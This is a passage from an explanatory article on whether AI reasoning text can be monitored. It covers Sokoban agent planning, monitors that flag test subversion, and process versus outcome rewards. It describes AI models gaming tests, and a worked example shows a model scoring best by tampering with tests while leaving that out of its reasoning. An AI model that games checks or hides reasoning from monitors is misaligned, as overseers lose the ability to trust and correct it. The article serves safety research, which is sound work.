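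To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues changed the activations to favor a longer route over a shorter one. Changes in the final layer made the agent itself take the longer route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along a longer route in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how the network backtracks. It extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last steps, so that another route can take over. The researchers consider the network a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs slightly from its reward. The reward includes a small penalty for every step, but the activations that score a route don't depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because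 that route connects first.

This took a lot of work, even though the network is small and plays only one game. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state by hand and couldn't interpret 21 of them.

### What people can learn from the text

Reading a chain of thought is much easier. OpenAI had another model read the coding agent's reasoning and actions, and this monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

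In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested how well this works more generally. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour from what it can see. In one kind of test, they add a hint to a question, see whether the model's answers change, and ask a monitor whether the hint influenced the model. They score monitors by

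true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Monitors with access to only the reasoning did much better than those with access to only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning hadn't materially reduced monitorability in the models tested. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, although it uses more computation. Developers therefore have some choice about how much of the reasoning people can read.

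Monitoring a model's reasoning doesn't always require more text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma model with a version that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. It reports similar monitorability for the two, even though the second model wrote shorter chains of thought.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why reasoning text can be informative. On hard tasks, a model may have to write out its reasoning because it can do only a limited number of steps in a row internally. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, which is a less dependable reason. Even when a model has to write, the text may leave out some of its reasoning, including the part that matters for safety. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning.

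A particular weakness of written search is that models often leave out the test, as Gandhi and colleagues' small Qwen model did, and readers need the test to see what the search is for. In Countdown, a reader can work this out from where the model stops, but it would be much harder if the model were choosing between business plans. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer (coverage) separately from whether a reader can follow it (legibility).

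A model's text can also omit what drove its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) finds that standard reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward while its text under-reports the shortcuts it uses. Deliberate concealment is another concern, although OpenAI found in March 2026 that its models were poor at controlling their reasoning text.

### The safety case for and against rewarding steps

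Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it rewards the model for following reasoning that people endorse. Outcome supervision rewards any method that produces the right result, including subverting a test. Korbak and colleagues add that process supervision could help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses process supervision more sparingly. It removes attempts from training when the answer and the quality of the reasoning don't match, as when a right answer comes with bad reasoning. This keeps the model from learning from lucky guesses, but training still favors text that the grader rates highly.

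The danger is that a model can make its reasoning look better without changing what it does. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 30% of the time, and tampering with the tests always works. Passing earns 1, and a grader subtracts 0.8 if the reasoning mentions tampering. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average, open tampering earns 0.2, and tampering without mentioning it earns 1, so the model scores best by tampering and leaving it out of its reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that rewarding the reasoning text directly could reduce monitorability in practice.

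This argument applies more to some kinds of step-level credit than to others. VinePPO scores a step by how often the model succeeds when it continues from there, regardless of how the text looks. A process reward model scores the text itself, so the model being trained can learn to write text that it scores highly. Finer credit is therefore less likely to make the text an unreliable record than rewards for reasoning that looks good.

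Rewarding the text doesn't always make it less informative. The effect depends on whether the reward favors text that informs a reader or text that merely pleases one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a method that rewards a model's reasoning if it helps another model predict what the first would do with a different input. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, and improved it in models that hadn't.

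Outcome-only training doesn't guarantee readable text either. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, since its reward didn't depend on the language of the reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The added reward depended only on the language of the text, so it didn't encourage a more faithful account of the model's reasoning.

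Mixing languages is a fairly mild problem, because a monitor that reads both can still follow the text. Korbak and colleagues worry more about text drifting away from ordinary language altogether, which earlier research suggests can happen with outcome rewards. Guan and colleagues' results are reassuring about the models of late 2025. But *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that reasoning becomes harder to monitor when the reward doesn't match what developers intended, so a flawed outcome reward can have this effect too.

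Developers have sometimes rewarded the text by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function when Anthropic trained its Claude Mythos model. The error also affected two earlier models. OpenAI made a similar mistake and concluded that it probably hadn't done much harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

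### When the written search gets shorter

SDPO, which gives each token its own credit, made responses much shorter. The missing search could have moved into the activations, vanished or become unnecessary. Accuracy and activations together could distinguish these:

| What happened to the search | Accuracy on new problems of the same kind | Evidence in the activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It moved inside the network | Stays about the same | Unwritten candidates that affect the answer |
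| It vanished | Falls | Few or no such candidates |
| It became unnecessary | Stays about the same | A direct route to the answer |

The explanations can each be partly true. In mathematics, SDPO lowered accuracy on new problems, so internal search can't have fully replaced whatever the model stopped writing. In chemistry, accuracy didn't fall, so the search may have become unnecessary. But Hübotter and colleagues measured accuracy and length, which can't rule out internal search.

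Models can do some reasoning in their activations instead of in the text. When Qin and colleagues left a step out of their Countdown training examples, the model apparently did that step without writing it down. A long search would be harder to do this way, because in Xu and colleagues' experiment, models that had to answer without writing out their steps could follow only about five to seven of them.

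Finding the answer early in a model's activations doesn't show that the model searched for it there. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* uses probes to detect when a model already has its final answer but keeps writing. Stopping at that point saved up to 68% of tokens with little loss of accuracy. How often models kept writing after they had the answer depended on task difficulty. The later text may have been unnecessary, in which case removing it wouldn't require any search to move into the activations. But the probes don't show whether the model recalled the answer or compared several candidates internally.

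A better test would follow Bush and colleagues' approach. In the puzzle above, researchers could probe for "30 + 4" and "30 − 25" before the model writes either. They could then check whether the first weakens when it doesn't lead to a solution, and whether strengthening it changes what the model writes. If such candidates became more common as the text got shorter, and changing them affected the answer, that would be good evidence that the search had moved out of the text.

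Researchers could also give the model more time, for example by letting it write meaningless filler before it answers. Better answers would suggest that it was using the time for internal computation, though not necessarily for search. A lack of improvement would be ambiguous. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), extra time began to help the agent within the first 70 million training steps. As training continued, the extra time helped more on hard levels but less on medium ones. The agent may have learned to plan the medium levels faster or needed less planning to solve them.

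The Sokoban agents also show that internal search can arise under ordinary step-level credit. Guez and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. They deducted 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Training credited individual moves using a critic's estimates of the value at each step. This credit was much finer than GRPO's, yet the agent learned to form routes, drop them and try others.

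The Sokoban result doesn't show that finer credit moves search out of a language model's text. The Sokoban agent had nowhere to write, and the experiments didn't compare it with one that received the same credit for every move. Its network can also feed the output of its last layer back into its first. As Korbak and colleagues point out, an ordinary transformer can send information from later layers back to earlier ones only by writing it down, so it is less able to carry out a long search internally.
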